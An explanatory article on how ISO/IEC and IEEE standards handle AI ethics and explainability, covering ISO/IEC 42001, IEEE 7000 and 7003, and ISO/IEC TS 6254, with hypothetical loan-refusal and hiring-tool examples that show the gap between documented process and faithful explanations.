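# ISO and IEEE standards for ethical and explainable AI, and why they have been slow

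## What are AI standards, and who are ISO and IEEE?

A technical standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out agreed requirements or guidance, so that different organisations can make compatible products or test them in the same way. For example, ISO 216 sets the size of A4 paper at 210 by 297 millimetres, so one company's paper fits another company's printer. AI standards apply the same idea to AI systems. They cover vocabulary, data quality, testing and risk management, as well as ethics and explainability (roughly, the property that lets people understand why a system behaved as it did).

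The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards together. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, writes its own standards through its Standards Association (IEEE SA).

A company has to follow a standard only when a law refers to it or a customer writes it into a contract. International Standards still have a special status under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, as ISO/IEC (2026) point out in the *Directives, Part 1*, the rulebook that ISO and IEC share. Under that agreement, governments should generally base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist.

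A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that produces a number, such as 68 correct answers out of 100. A standard can govern how testers arrive at that number. EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) describes one such standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, which Singapore has proposed on methods for testing generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like). A common method is useful because two laboratories that word their prompts differently can get different scores from the same model.

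A company writes its AI principles alone. Its managers can promise explainable systems, decide for themselves what counts as explainable, and drop the promise the next year. They cannot rewrite an ISO or IEEE standard that way, because any change needs the agreement of people outside the company.

### Kinds of document, and what a certificate means

The documents that ISO and IEEE publish differ a good deal in force, though people tend to call them all "standards". ISO treats International Standards as its core product. It publishes a technical specification (TS) when a subject is still developing or when members cannot yet agree on an International Standard, and it gathers feedback with the aim of converting the TS into one later. A technical report (TR) only provides information, such as survey data or a description of the state of the art.

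IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual* classifies documents by how firmly they direct the reader. A standard in the strict sense contains mandatory requirements, a recommended practice presents the procedures IEEE prefers, and a guide suggests alternative approaches without clearly recommending any. IEEE can also issue any of these for trial use for up to three years.

| Body | Type of document | An AI example |
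|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC | International Standard | ISO/IEC 42001, on management systems for AI |
| ISO/IEC | Technical specification | ISO/IEC TS 6254, on explainability |
| ISO/IEC | Technical report | ISO/IEC TR 24368, on ethical and societal concerns |
| IEEE | Standard | IEEE 7001, on transparency of autonomous systems |
| IEEE | Recommended practice | IEEE 2841, on evaluating deep learning |
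| IEEE | Guide | IEEE 2894, on an architecture for explainable AI |

A "P" before an IEEE number marks a project rather than a finished document. For example, IEEE SA's *IEEE portfolio of AIS technology and impact standards and standards projects* includes P2976, a project to define the requirements an AI system must meet "to be recognized as explainable".

A single document contains both normative text, which a user must follow to claim conformity, and informative text, which explains or advises. The verb usually distinguishes them, because IEEE uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. In a hypothetical lending standard, an auditor could check a bank's files against "The bank shall record the reason for each refusal", but would have very little to check for "The bank should consider the needs of applicants".

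Conformity assessment is the checking of a product, process, person or organisation against stated requirements. ISO's *Conformity assessment* lists testing, inspection and certification as forms of it. In certification, an independent body gives written assurance, called a certificate, that the requirements have been met. ISO does not certify anyone itself; commercial and public certification bodies do, and accreditation bodies vouch for them. ISO names Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated as the international authority on accreditation.

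A certifier needs requirements to certify against, but some International Standards, such as ISO 20400 on sustainable purchasing, contain only recommendations. *ISO 20400 certification* (2023), a note for buyers, warns that offers of certification against that standard "have no value" for this reason. Similarly, if an AI supplier advertises compliance with an ISO guidance document, a certifier can confirm little about the claim.

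Certificates also differ in what they cover, because some standards address an organisation's processes and others address a product's properties. ISO/IEC 42001 is a process standard. According to AI Standards Hub, a British catalogue of AI standards, it sets requirements for establishing, running and continually improving a management system for AI. IEEE 7001 instead defines testable levels of transparency for autonomous systems, including care robots, medical diagnosis software and chatbots, and leaves the design to the developer. A bank could hold a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and still give refused borrowers poor explanations, because the auditor would have examined how the bank manages its AI without testing whether any one model's explanations were right.

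### How the two bodies work

The members of ISO and IEC are national standards bodies, such as ANSI for the United States, BSI for the United Kingdom and SAC for China. A company or university that wants a say generally goes through its national body. In joint ISO and IEC committees, each country has one vote. A national body can join a committee as a participating member, which must vote and contribute to meetings, or as an observer, which may comment and attend. A participating member that misses a required ballot gets a reminder, and becomes an observer if it doesn't respond satisfactorily within four weeks.

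Working groups of experts under the committee draft the standards. National bodies appoint most of these experts, who act in a personal capacity, not as national representatives. The committee and its working groups proceed by consensus, which under the Directives means resolving substantial objections before a text can become an International Standard.

The AI committee is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42). Its parent, JTC 1, is the joint committee for information technology, which resolved to create SC 42 at a 2017 meeting in Vladivostok. SC 42 first met in April 2018 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). Wael William Diab of the United States has chaired it since the start, and ANSI provides the secretariat. Other countries lead much of the detailed work. In late 2024, the five main working groups had convenors from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China. ISO lists the European Commission, UNESCO,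 Consumers International and IEEE among the outside organisations that take part as liaisons. Liaisons can put people into working groups, but only the national bodies vote.

Chairs and convenors must set their national positions aside, but governments still count the standards their countries lead. In November 2026 China's market regulator announced that the country had led the development of 78 international AI standards, 29 foundational and 49 for particular sectors (People's Daily Online, *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI*, 2026). SC 42 had published far fewer than 78 documents by the middle of that year, so the figure must include other committees' work, drafts, or both.

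SC 42 has nevertheless grown quickly. In December 2020, ISO counted 6 published documents, 31 participating members and 16 observers. By June 2026, ISO's catalogue listed 43 published documents, six of them on big data, and another 49 in preparation. The organisers of the committee's April 2026 meeting in Singapore expected more than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts. Whatever has delayed work on explainability has not stopped the committee from publishing on other subjects.

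At IEEE, volunteers in a working group write the draft, and a standards committee supervises the project throughout. A separate balloting group then votes on the text. Some projects have individual membership, with one vote per person, and others have entity membership, with one vote per company or other organisation. IEEE SA keeps model procedures for both. Because IEEE has no national delegations, an engineer or a philosopher can directly join a project with individual membership, which is harder at ISO.

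IEEE also started working on AI earlier. IEEE 1232, a standard for AI-based diagnostic software, was in force by 2010. Its work on ethics dates from 2016, when it released the first version of *Ethically Aligned Design*, a long set of principles and recommendations for autonomous and intelligent systems. One of those recommendations led directly to the working group that wrote IEEE 7001, according to AI Standards Hub's *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems*.

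Some of the finished texts are free to read, but others are not. IEEE 7001, published in March 2022, is free through the IEEE GET programme. ISO/IEC (2025) charge 204 Swiss francs for TS 6254, the specification on explainability. A bank can easily afford that, but it is a lot of money for a student, or for a borrower who wants to see what good practice would have looked like. SC 42 has shown some unease about paywalls, and in April 2023 it backed a request to make its vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, free.

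### Ways to explain a refused loan

The standards on explainability are written for readers who already know something about the methods researchers use. One example can introduce most of these methods. A bank uses a model to estimate how likely applicants are to repay a loan. The bank refuses a woman a loan, and she asks why.

A loan refusal is easiest to explain when the model is a short list of rules, such as refusing anyone whose repayments on existing debts exceed 40% of income or who missed a payment in the past year. A clerk can find the rule that applied. Researchers call this an inherently interpretable model, because a person can see from its structure how it reaches a result. This advantage fades as the list grows, since nobody can take in four thousand rules.

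If the model is a neural network with millions of learned numbers, no clerk can find the reason for a refusal by reading them. The bank then needs a post hoc explanation, made by analysing the trained model. The explanation can be local, covering this one refusal, or global, covering how the model treats applicants in general. The woman wants a local explanation, while a regulator looking for discrimination would start with a global one. An accurate statement that "debt matters most across all applicants" might not help her if her case is unusual.

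Feature attribution is a common local method that scores how much each input contributed to the output. Suppose the model gives a typical applicant a 70% chance of repaying. With the woman's high debts and everything else typical, the figure is 50%. With her missed payment and typical debts, it is 60%. With both, it is 30%, so the two facts together lower her chance by 40 percentage points. The debts account for 20 of those points if the analyst changes them first (from 70 to 50), but 30 if the analyst changes the missed payment first (from 60 to 30). One well-known solution, the Shapley value from game theory, averages each input's effect over every possible order. It assigns 25 points to the debts and 15 to the missed payment, for a total of 40. Other methods divide the total differently and define a "typical" applicant differently, so two competent analysts can produce different scores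 for the same refusal.

She may find a counterfactual explanation more useful. This is a statement of what would have changed the result, such as "if your debts had been €3,000 lower, you would have got the loan". It gives her something to act on, though it leaves out most of how the model works.

Any of these explanations can sound sensible and be wrong. Suppose the network relied on her postcode. Many households in her district have heavy debts, so an explanation based on debt would fit most of the refusals there, and she would probably believe it. But it would lack faithfulness, meaning it would not reflect what produced the output. An analyst could catch the error by changing the debts while keeping the postcode fixed, and seeing that the estimate barely moved. This problem hardly arises with the short list of rules, because the rules are both the model and the explanation.

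Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a network's internal computations to work out what they do. In the loan case, they might find a group of units that becomes active for certain postcodes, switch those units off, and run the application again. If the network then approved the loan, they would have good evidence that the postcode signal helped cause the refusal. They would still have to explain the finding in words the woman could use.

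## What have ISO and IEEE published on the ethics of AI?

ISO and IEC have published four main documents on the ethics of AI. IEEE has published a book of principles and two directly relevant standards, and runs a certification scheme. Nearly all of this material concerns how an organisation should reach its decisions. None of it sets a limit on, for example, how much more often a hiring tool may reject women than men.

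| Document | Current edition | What an organisation has to do |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24028, on trustworthiness | First, May 2020 | Nothing, because it only provides information |
| ISO/IEC TR 24368, on ethical and societal concerns | First, August 2022 | Nothing, for the same reason |
| ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems | First, December 2023 | Run and document a system for managing its AI |
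| ISO/IEC 42005, on impact assessment | First, May 2025 | Nothing, because it only gives guidance |
| *Ethically Aligned Design* | First edition, 2019 | Nothing, because it only makes recommendations |
| IEEE 7000, on ethics in system design | 2021 | Turn stakeholders' values into design requirements |
| IEEE 7003, on algorithmic bias | 2024 (on sale from January 2025) | Look for bias throughout a system's life and record the results |
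| IEEE CertifAIEd | A certification scheme | Give an assessor evidence about a product |

BSI, the British standards body, lists the technical reports *ISO/IEC TR 24028:2020* and *ISO/IEC TR 24368:2022* as current in its catalogue.

### Two overviews from ISO and IEC

ISO/IEC TR 24368 surveys the ethical and social problems that AI can cause. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC TR 24368:2022* (2023), an Indian edition with identical text, sorts AI principles into 14 themes, among them accountability, privacy, human control and labour practices. It introduces virtue ethics, utilitarianism and deontology (the ethics of duty), and outlines a five-step ethical review in which a company identifies the issue, gets the facts, weighs the alternatives, decides, and later reflects on the outcome. A company considering whether to screen job applicants by video could complete all five steps and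 decide either for or against it.

The committee deliberately left the answer open. According to its scope, the report "is not intended to advocate for any specific set of values". It defines fairness partly in terms of "societal norms and beliefs", and a note adds that views of fairness vary with culture, generation, place and politics. It also distinguishes fairness from the absence of bias, defining bias as a systematic difference in treatment. A tool for hiring forklift drivers that favours applicants with forklift licences is biased in this sense, but few people would call it unfair.

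TR 24028 is older and more technical. It defines trustworthiness as "the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way", as quoted in *ISO/IEC TR 24028:2020*, a summary on the software architecture site arc42. Its discussion of explanation is more useful. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC TR 24028:2020* (2022) distinguishes causal, epistemic and justificatory explanations.

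Suppose a hiring tool ranks applicants for warehouse jobs, and it places a woman who took two years off to care for a child near the bottom. A causal explanation would show how the gap in her career lowered her score. An epistemic explanation would give reasons to believe that such gaps predict poor work. A justificatory explanation would give reasons why an employer may fairly rank people on this basis. The company might have only the causal explanation, which is the only one of the three that feature attribution can provide.

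TR 24028 also considers systems that cannot produce a meaningful causal explanation unsuitable for products where people expect a high level of explainability. Sensitive personal data and significant effects on people's welfare are among the factors that raise the expected level. One of the report's examples is a system that shows certain job advertisements only to men. A hiring tool would therefore need good explanations, but vendors are not obliged to follow this advice.

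The same report lists qualities to look for in an explanation, such as whether similar cases get similar explanations, and whether the output changes sharply when an analyst removes the inputs with the highest scores. It sets no minimum standard for any of them, and its scope excludes levels of trustworthiness. Its idea of transparency is demanding because it involves opening data, algorithms and training methods to outside inspection. ISO's later definition requires only the communication of appropriate information, so a short document from the vendor might be enough.

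### ISO/IEC 42001 and the company's paperwork

ISO/IEC 42001 is the only one of the four ISO/IEC documents that a certifier can use, because the others contain no requirements. Its requirements are for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, objectives and processes through which an organisation directs its AI work. The standard shares its clause numbers and much of its wording with ISO's other management system standards (ISO/IEC, 2023, introduction), so a company that already follows ISO 9001 on quality will find the layout familiar.

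IEC (2023) lists ISO/IEC 42001 as edition 1.0, published on 18 December 2023. European bodies have since adopted it, and iTeh Standards' *SIST EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) lists a Slovenian edition from May 2026. Following the standard still does not satisfy the EU's AI Act, as a later section explains.

The company that makes the warehouse hiring tool serves as an example here. The details of the tool are invented, but the steps below follow the full text in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023), another identical edition.

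The company's managers first decide which products and departments the system will cover. They write an AI policy, assign responsibilities and set criteria for acceptable risk. Staff then assess what could go wrong with the hiring tool, how likely it is, and how it would affect the company, individuals and society. They also carry out an impact assessment, which focuses on the people and societies affected and must cover foreseeable misuse, such as a busy recruiter rejecting everyone outside the top ten without opening their CVs.

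Next, the company chooses its controls, which are measures that change a risk. Annex A of the standard lists 38, and the company doesn't have to use them all. It must write a statement of applicability, which lists the controls the company considers necessary and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. It would probably keep the controls on data quality, testing, event logs and complaints from outsiders. If it built the whole tool itself, it might exclude the one on suppliers. Designated managers then approve the plan and formally accept whatever risk remains.

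After the launch, the company must monitor results, audit itself at planned intervals, correct any failures to meet the requirements, and repeat its assessments when it plans significant changes. A certifier would find a policy, two kinds of assessment, the statement of applicability, test records, audit reports and management review records.

The tool itself changes only if something in the file leads someone to change it. Suppose the company tests it on 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and it shortlists 200 of the men and 120 of the women. The women's rate is 60% of the men's. If the company has decided that the figure must be at least 80%, the tool fails, and the engineers might remove career gaps from the inputs and test again. If the company has settled on 50%, the tool passes. ISO/IEC 42001 contains neither number. (The 80% figure is a rule of thumb that US federal agencies adopted in 1978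 for spotting possible discrimination. The AI policy has to include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, so a company could not simply ignore the law where it sells the tool.)

Neither the requirements in clauses 4 to 10 of the standard nor any of its 38 controls mention explainability. The closest controls cover documentation and information for users, and the company decides what information is necessary. The users of this tool are recruiters, so the company could meet the user information control with a leaflet for them and tell rejected applicants nothing.

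Annex B, which gives guidance on carrying out the controls, is more specific. It recommends considering transparency and explainability when assessing effects on individuals, and documenting how the company will check whether people who make decisions with the system, or are subject to them, "can adequately interpret the AI system outputs". That would cover both recruiters and applicants. ISO labels this annex normative, but almost all of it uses "should", and a company need not justify omitting any of the guidance. Annex C, which is informative, describes explainability as giving people the important factors behind a result in a form they can understand, and lists a lack of explainability as a possible source of risk.

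A certified company could therefore reject applicants without an explanation, unless the law or its own policy and risk assessment required one.

ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on how and when to perform the impact assessment and how to document it, according to IEC (2025). The contents list in the final draft, which ISO/IEC (2025) circulated that January, indicates the work involved. An organisation decides who will do the assessment and sets thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses. It records the system's purpose, data, models, languages and region, along with the people it affects, and then considers benefits, harms, failures and misuse. According to BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42005:2025* (2025), the published version includes a template and a taxonomy of harms and benefits.

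A template like this makes it harder for the hiring company to leave some things out. A form with a space for directly affected people should prompt someone to write "applicants", even if the product team has been thinking only about recruiters. The company still decides how serious each harm is and whether to launch.

### From *Ethically Aligned Design* to IEEE 7000

IEEE followed the 2016 version of *Ethically Aligned Design* with another for comment in 2017 and a finished first edition of nearly 300 pages in 2019. The book sets out eight general principles: human rights, well-being, data agency (people's control over their own data), effectiveness, transparency, accountability, awareness of misuse, and competence. Alongside the book, IEEE volunteers began work on the 7000 series of standards to give the principles a more practical form. The series includes IEEE 7001 on transparency, which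 a later section covers.

IEEE 7000 sets out a process for dealing with ethical concerns while a team designs a system. IEEE approved it in June 2021 and published it that September. It covers all kinds of products and services, including AI. ISO/IEC 42001 addresses how a whole company manages AI, whereas a team applies IEEE 7000 to one design project. ISO/IEC/IEEE (2022) list five processes, which might run as follows for the hiring tool.

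1. **Concept of operations and context exploration.** The team describes how the tool will work in practice and whom it will affect. It lists recruiters and warehouse managers, but also applicants, trade unions and people whose disabilities have interrupted their careers.
2. **Ethical values elicitation and prioritisation.** The team asks these stakeholders about the benefits and harms they expect, the tool's effect on people's character, and the duties it might breach. These questions come from utilitarianism, virtue ethics and duty ethics, and the team also considers the ethical traditions of the place where the tool will run. Applicants might raise fairness to carers, and recruiters might raise their freedom to use their own judgement. The team then ranks the values.
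3. **Ethical requirements definition.** The team turns each value into ethical value requirements, which need to be specific enough to guide the design. "Fairness to carers" could become "Time spent caring for a relative shall not lower an applicant's rank."
4. **Ethical risk-based design.** Engineers look for ways in which the tool could break each requirement, and choose features that reduce the risk. Deleting a field called "career gap" would not be enough here, because the model could work out the gap from employment dates. They might replace the dates with total years of relevant experience, then test pairs of CVs that differ only in whether there is a gap.
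5. **Transparency management.** Throughout the project, the team tells stakeholders how it is dealing with the values they raised.

The standard emphasises traceability, which means that readers of the project's records can follow a value through to a requirement and then to a feature. If a new engineer wants to restore the employment dates to improve accuracy, the records will show why the team removed them, which is an advantage over a page of principles. However, the result depends on who takes part in the second process. If the team never speaks to a carer, it may never write the requirement, and the records will look just as orderly.

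ISO and IEC have adopted IEEE 7000-2021 as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000:2022. According to its foreword, JTC 1 took the standard over under a fast-track procedure agreed between ISO and IEEE. The ballot on the final draft ran from 20 May to 7 October 2022, and publication followed in November. BSI's *ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000:2022* (2022) lists this version as current. The adoption of this AI-relevant ethics standard went through SC 7, the subcommittee for software and systems engineering, rather than SC 42.

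For the hypothetical hiring tool, the two standards compare like this:

| | IEEE 7000 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | One design project | The company's management of AI |
| Main paperwork | Concept of operations, ranked values, ethical value requirements, design decisions | AI policy, risk and impact assessments, statement of applicability, audit reports |
| Changes to the tool | Employment dates removed, paired CVs tested | Event logs, a channel for complaints, and changes to the ranking if the company's own criteria call for them |
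| Who sets the pass mark for fairness | The project team and its managers | The company |

### IEEE 7003 and CertifAIEd

IEEE 7003-2024 addresses algorithmic bias. IEEE started work on it in 2017 and published it in January 2025. Developers who follow it keep a "bias profile", a record of how they have considered bias from the first design decisions through to use. They identify who could gain or lose from the system, check whether the data represent those people, and monitor for drift (changes in the data or surroundings that make earlier tests out of date). The standard also covers the choice of validation data and the limits within which developers intend an algorithm to work.

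The hiring company would have to consider, for instance, whether its training data came from years when the warehouse employed very few women. If it later sold the tool to hospitals, the bias profile should show that nobody had tested it on nurses. IEEE 7003 gives an assessor more to look for than a general duty to consider fairness would, but it does not set one measure of bias, or a maximum amount, for every system.

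CertifAIEd is IEEE's certification scheme for AI ethics. It grew out of a programme that IEEE started in 2018 and has sets of criteria on transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. Each set breaks its subject down into factors that help and factors that hinder, and assessors ask for evidence about them. Successful applicants get a mark for a particular product or service. For a job seeker, this mark is more relevant than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate because someone has examined the tool in question. But much of the evidence is documents, so the mark doesn't guarantee any particular error rate or shortlisting rate.

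### Procedures and outcomes

The main criticism of these standards is that they certify that procedures exist, while the public cares about what the system does. The standards bodies' own descriptions partly support this. Danish Standards' *ISO/IEC 42001* explains that the standard provides a way to manage risks across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". The scope reproduced in the Standards Council of Canada's *ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000:2022* states that IEEE 7000 gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms for values such as fairness and privacy.

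In the hiring example, one company could require women's shortlisting rate to reach 80% of men's, while a rival could accept 50%. Both could keep excellent records and hold valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. A buyer could not tell from the certificates that the thresholds differed, and might reasonably assume they were the same.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to evaluate its performance, check that its plans for reducing risk work, and review them when they don't. According to a definition in the standard, controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". If the company promised 80% and kept shipping a tool that reached 60%, an auditor would have good grounds to object. The weakness is that the company chooses the target, and nobody has to publish it.

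Defenders of process standards reply that values differ by context, so only a process can be general. TR 24368 takes this position on fairness, and IEEE 7000 requires teams to consider the values of the culture where the system will run. A single number can go wrong even within one warehouse, which supports their reply.

Suppose the job requires a forklift licence, and 300 of 1,000 male applicants have one, compared with 150 of 1,000 female applicants. A tool that shortlists every licence holder and nobody else will select women at half the rate of men. To raise that ratio to 80%, the company would have to shortlist 90 women without licences or leave out 113 men who have them. US law lets employers defend requirements that the job really needs, but someone has to judge whether the job needs them. Laws also differ between countries. French law generally prevents employers from recording applicants'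 ethnicity, so a standard that required them to compare ethnic groups would be very hard to follow there.

This is a good argument against a single worldwide threshold, but a weak one against requiring disclosure. A standard could require vendors to name their measure of fairness, state their target and publish the result, while leaving the target to local law. Buyers could then see the difference between 80% and 50%. New York City's law on automated hiring tools, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, takes a similar approach. It requires employers to get an independent bias audit and publish the selection rates, but sets no pass mark.

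The early results were poor. Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Because the law gave employers considerable discretion over whether it covered their tools, the researchers could not tell how many of the others had broken it. An outcome rule therefore also needs clear definitions and someone to enforce it.

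The argument from context is even weaker for explanations. The clarity of an explanation depends on the audience, but whether a career gap lowered an applicant's score is a question of fact, with the same answer in every country. A general standard for faithfulness is therefore easier to imagine than one for fairness, provided that researchers can agree on how to measure faithfulness.

Researchers have studied whether older process certificates change behaviour. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash, 2005) examined more than 3,000 US facilities subject to clean air rules and found that those certified to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, reduced their emissions more than the others did. ISO 14001 sets no emission limits, so this is probably the best evidence that a pure process standard can improve outcomes.

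ISO 9001 has a more mixed record. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (David Levine and Michael Toffel, 2010) compared nearly 1,000 companies in California. Those that adopted the standard survived longer and grew faster than similar companies that did not. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not. Better-run companies may be more likely to seek certification, and matching them with similar companies only partly corrects for this.

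In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), Benjamin Edelman found that websites with a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Dubious sites had more to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe's standards were too lax to keep them out. The same could happen with AI certificates if vendors with weak products seek them most eagerly and certifiers compete for their fees. Researchers would need the error and selection rates of certified and uncertified tools to find out, but ISO/IEC 42001 does not require anyone to publish them.

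## What does ISO's specification on explainability say?

ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company decide how far to explain its AI systems. For advice on doing so, the company can use ISO/IEC TS 6254, which ISO and IEC published in September 2025 after several years of drafting. BSI's *Global guidance set to drive trust and transparency in AI decision-making* (2025) describes the specification as a more detailed complement to ISO/IEC 42001 that should make credit decisions clearer. INCITS (2026), the US committee for information technology standards, has since prepared an identical American edition.

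The main text is just under 50 pages long. It covers who needs explanations and why (clause 6), when to work on them during a system's life (clause 7), how to describe the explanation needed (clause 8) and which methods can provide it (clause 9). Three annexes add about 17 pages.

### Who needs an explanation, and when

Clause 6 describes the objectives of ten kinds of stakeholder, from developers and data providers to auditors and public authorities. Developers can change the system, so they benefit from an explanation of its inner workings. An AI user has to decide whether to rely on an output, and may later have to defend that choice. ISO/IEC give the examples of a judge who wants to know how reliable a bail risk score is, and a doctor considering overruling an unusual automated diagnosis.

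When a bank refuses a woman a loan, the loan officer is the AI user and the woman is an AI subject, meaning someone the system affects. The entry for AI subjects shares a single page with entries for at least six other roles, although refused applicants usually have the least chance of finding out what happened. The clause also blurs the roles a little, because its introduction gives a loan applicant as an example of an end user.

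Clause 7 covers a system's life from inception to retirement and treats explainability as both something to build and something to use. The bank's developers could build a component that gives reasons for refusals, test it before launch and check it again whenever they retrain the model. The same component could show the engineers that the model relies on postcodes in time to fix the problem.

### Rationales and justifications

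The specification defines explainability as a property that lets a given human audience comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour. The same model can therefore be explainable to the engineer who built it but not to an applicant it refuses, and a supplier that advertises an "explainable" model without naming the audience omits important information. Behaviour includes patterns as well as single decisions, so explainability also covers the reasons for a high refusal rate in one district.

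This concept is broader than some uses of the word, because it includes analysis and visualisation by people outside the system, but narrower than others, because it excludes transparency and AI literacy. The specification also does not distinguish explainability from interpretability, though some researchers do. IEEE's documents define several of these terms differently, as the next section explains.

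Reasons can be either rationales or justifications, and the two can be very different, as in the case of a refused loan. Suppose the bank's neural network refuses everyone from one district and approves everyone else. The refused applicant lives in that district and spends 45% of her income on debt repayments. The bank's written lending policy, which played no part in the network's training, is to refuse anyone who spends more than 40%.

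| Term | Meaning in TS 6254 | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | Information, or an analysis of it, on which the system bases its decisions | Her postcode led to the refusal |
| Justification | Information, or an analysis of it, that is sufficient to choose the decision | Her repayments exceed the 40% limit |
| Explanation | A rationale or justification in a form that humans can understand | A letter about either |
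| Behavioural accuracy | How well the results to which an explanation leads match the system's actual decisions | How often the 40% rule gives the same answer as the network |

A rationale for a single decision has to identify causes that affected the system when it made that decision. The rationale in the table does this, because changing only the postcode would have turned the woman's refusal into an approval.

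A justification must be sufficient for choosing the decision, but "without assumption on the set of causes that have affected the decision process". The woman's debts are sufficient under the bank's policy, so a letter about them could count as an explanation even though they had no effect on the network. The definitions do not require the bank to tell her which kind of letter she has received.

The specification defines a cause as a circumstance that can lead to the decision, but it leaves open whether the information must be sufficient for the network or for a person applying the bank's policy. The letter about debts would fail on the first reading, because debts never lead this network to refuse anyone, so the bank would naturally choose the second.

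Justifications do have good uses. If a doctor learns that a shadow on a scan supports a diagnosis, the doctor can look at the scan and judge, whatever the model relied on. However, clause 5 gives finding the causes of an incorrect decision, and checking that the system decided for the right reasons, as examples of what explainability is for. Only a rationale can do either. (A justification in this sense also differs from the justificatory explanation in ISO/IEC TR 24028, which gives reasons why a decision is fair. The bank could point to its 40% limit without defending it.)

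An earlier proposal would have ruled out the letter about debts. In January 2023, two experts helping to write the specification guided a public workshop on the draft. According to AI Standards Hub's *Output from workshop on ISO/IEC standards for AI transparency and explainability*, participants proposed a technical definition of explainability under which a system must "correctly produce the reasons for its own behavior". They also wanted transparency to mean the availability of "faithful" information, and debated whether "truthful" would be better. The published definitions don't include "correctly", "faithful" or "truthful". A drawback of the workshop's wording was that it required the system itself to produce the reasons, while the published definition also covers what an outside analyst can work out by observing the system.

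Behavioural accuracy does not fill the gap. Suppose the bank compares the 40% rule with 1,000 past decisions, in which the network refused all 200 applicants from the woman's district and approved the other 800. Repayments exceed 40% of income for 160 of the 200, and for 40 of the 800. The rule therefore matches the network on 160 refusals and 760 approvals, or 92% of cases, although the network ignores debts. It wrongly predicts approval for all 40 applicants from the district with lower debts. The result depends heavily on which applicants the bank checks, and the definition gives no guidance on choosing them.

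### Comprehension over faithfulness

Clause 6.1 goes further for members of the public. It notes that several paths often lead from input to output, and that an explanation can pick the inputs a person understands and controls. Such an explanation "can optimize for comprehension (and control) over faithfulness to the inner-workings". Under ISO's drafting rules, "can" expresses possibility and "may" expresses permission, so the sentence does not quite permit the practice. But clause 6.1 sets no limit on it, and clause 5 only makes the whole discussion of objectives subject to the concerns in Annex C.

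There is a reasonable case for this choice. Nobody can use a complete account of millions of learned numbers, so every explanation for the public has to leave a lot out. If the woman's debts and postcode both counted against her, and changing either would have been enough, a letter about the debts would be true and useful, because she can pay off a debt more easily than she can move house.

It works much less well for the network that looks only at postcodes. The woman might spend a year paying down her debts, apply again and get the same refusal. The letter would have given her a sense of control without giving her any, so it would fail even by the clause's own aims. It would also hide possible discrimination from her and from anyone she asked for help. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) accepts that a good explanation depends on goals, stakeholders and context, but counts unfaithful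 explanations among the poor ones that can lead to wrong decisions and manipulation.

US lending rules show that a bank can be both brief and accurate. The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help a refused applicant. It also requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors that the lender actually considered. An American bank that sent the letter about debts could therefore break the law while arguably meeting ISO's definition of an explanation. Yet the specification's introduction offers its methods as ways "to comply with regulatory requirements".

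Clause 6.1 would be much easier to defend if it distinguished leaving out a real cause from naming a false one. A bank has to leave out some causes to keep an explanation simple, but it can do that without blaming debts that made no difference.

### From a need to a method

Clause 8 provides terms for describing what an audience needs. Its headings include the audience's expertise, the scope, completeness and depth of the information, and whether the explanation is implicit or explicit. It then lists forms of explanation: numeric, visual, textual, structured, example-based and interactive. For the woman, the bank might specify a short text about one decision, written for a reader with no technical knowledge. The bank's engineers might prefer an interactive tool that covers the whole model.

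Technical constraints then narrow the choice of method. The specification splits "black box" into two terms. A closed box is a model from which a program can obtain only the outputs, while an opaque box is one whose structure people cannot understand. If the bank rents a list of ten rules from a supplier that keeps them secret, the model is closed but not opaque. The bank's own neural network is opaque, but its engineers can examine every number in it.

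Clause 9 sorts the methods into four main families. It devotes about nine pages to post hoc methods, seven to inherently interpretable components, four to architecture- and task-driven methods, and three to empirical analysis.

Empirical analysis involves testing how a model performs on chosen data or under chosen conditions. In ablation, for example, an analyst removes part of a system or its inputs and measures the effect. The bank could retrain its network without postcodes. If accuracy fell from 85% to 75%, the postcodes had been supplying useful information. If accuracy stayed the same, the original network might still have used postcodes, because the new one might have learned to use the address of the applicant's local branch instead.

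*Technologies for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2020) describes a common post hoc approach, which approximates a black box using its predictions for a set of similar inputs. An analyst could create 2,000 slightly altered copies of the woman's application, collect the network's estimate for each, and fit a simple formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula might show that a different postcode adds 40 points to her estimate and lower debts add none. This method works without access to the network's internals, but the formula holds only for applications like hers.

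The specification's list of abbreviations includes another post hoc technique, the contrastive explanations method. It searches for the smallest set of facts in an input that would produce the same result on their own, and for absent facts that would change the result if added. Unlike a justification, this method requires the analyst to test on the model itself whether the facts are sufficient, and the woman's debts would fail that test.

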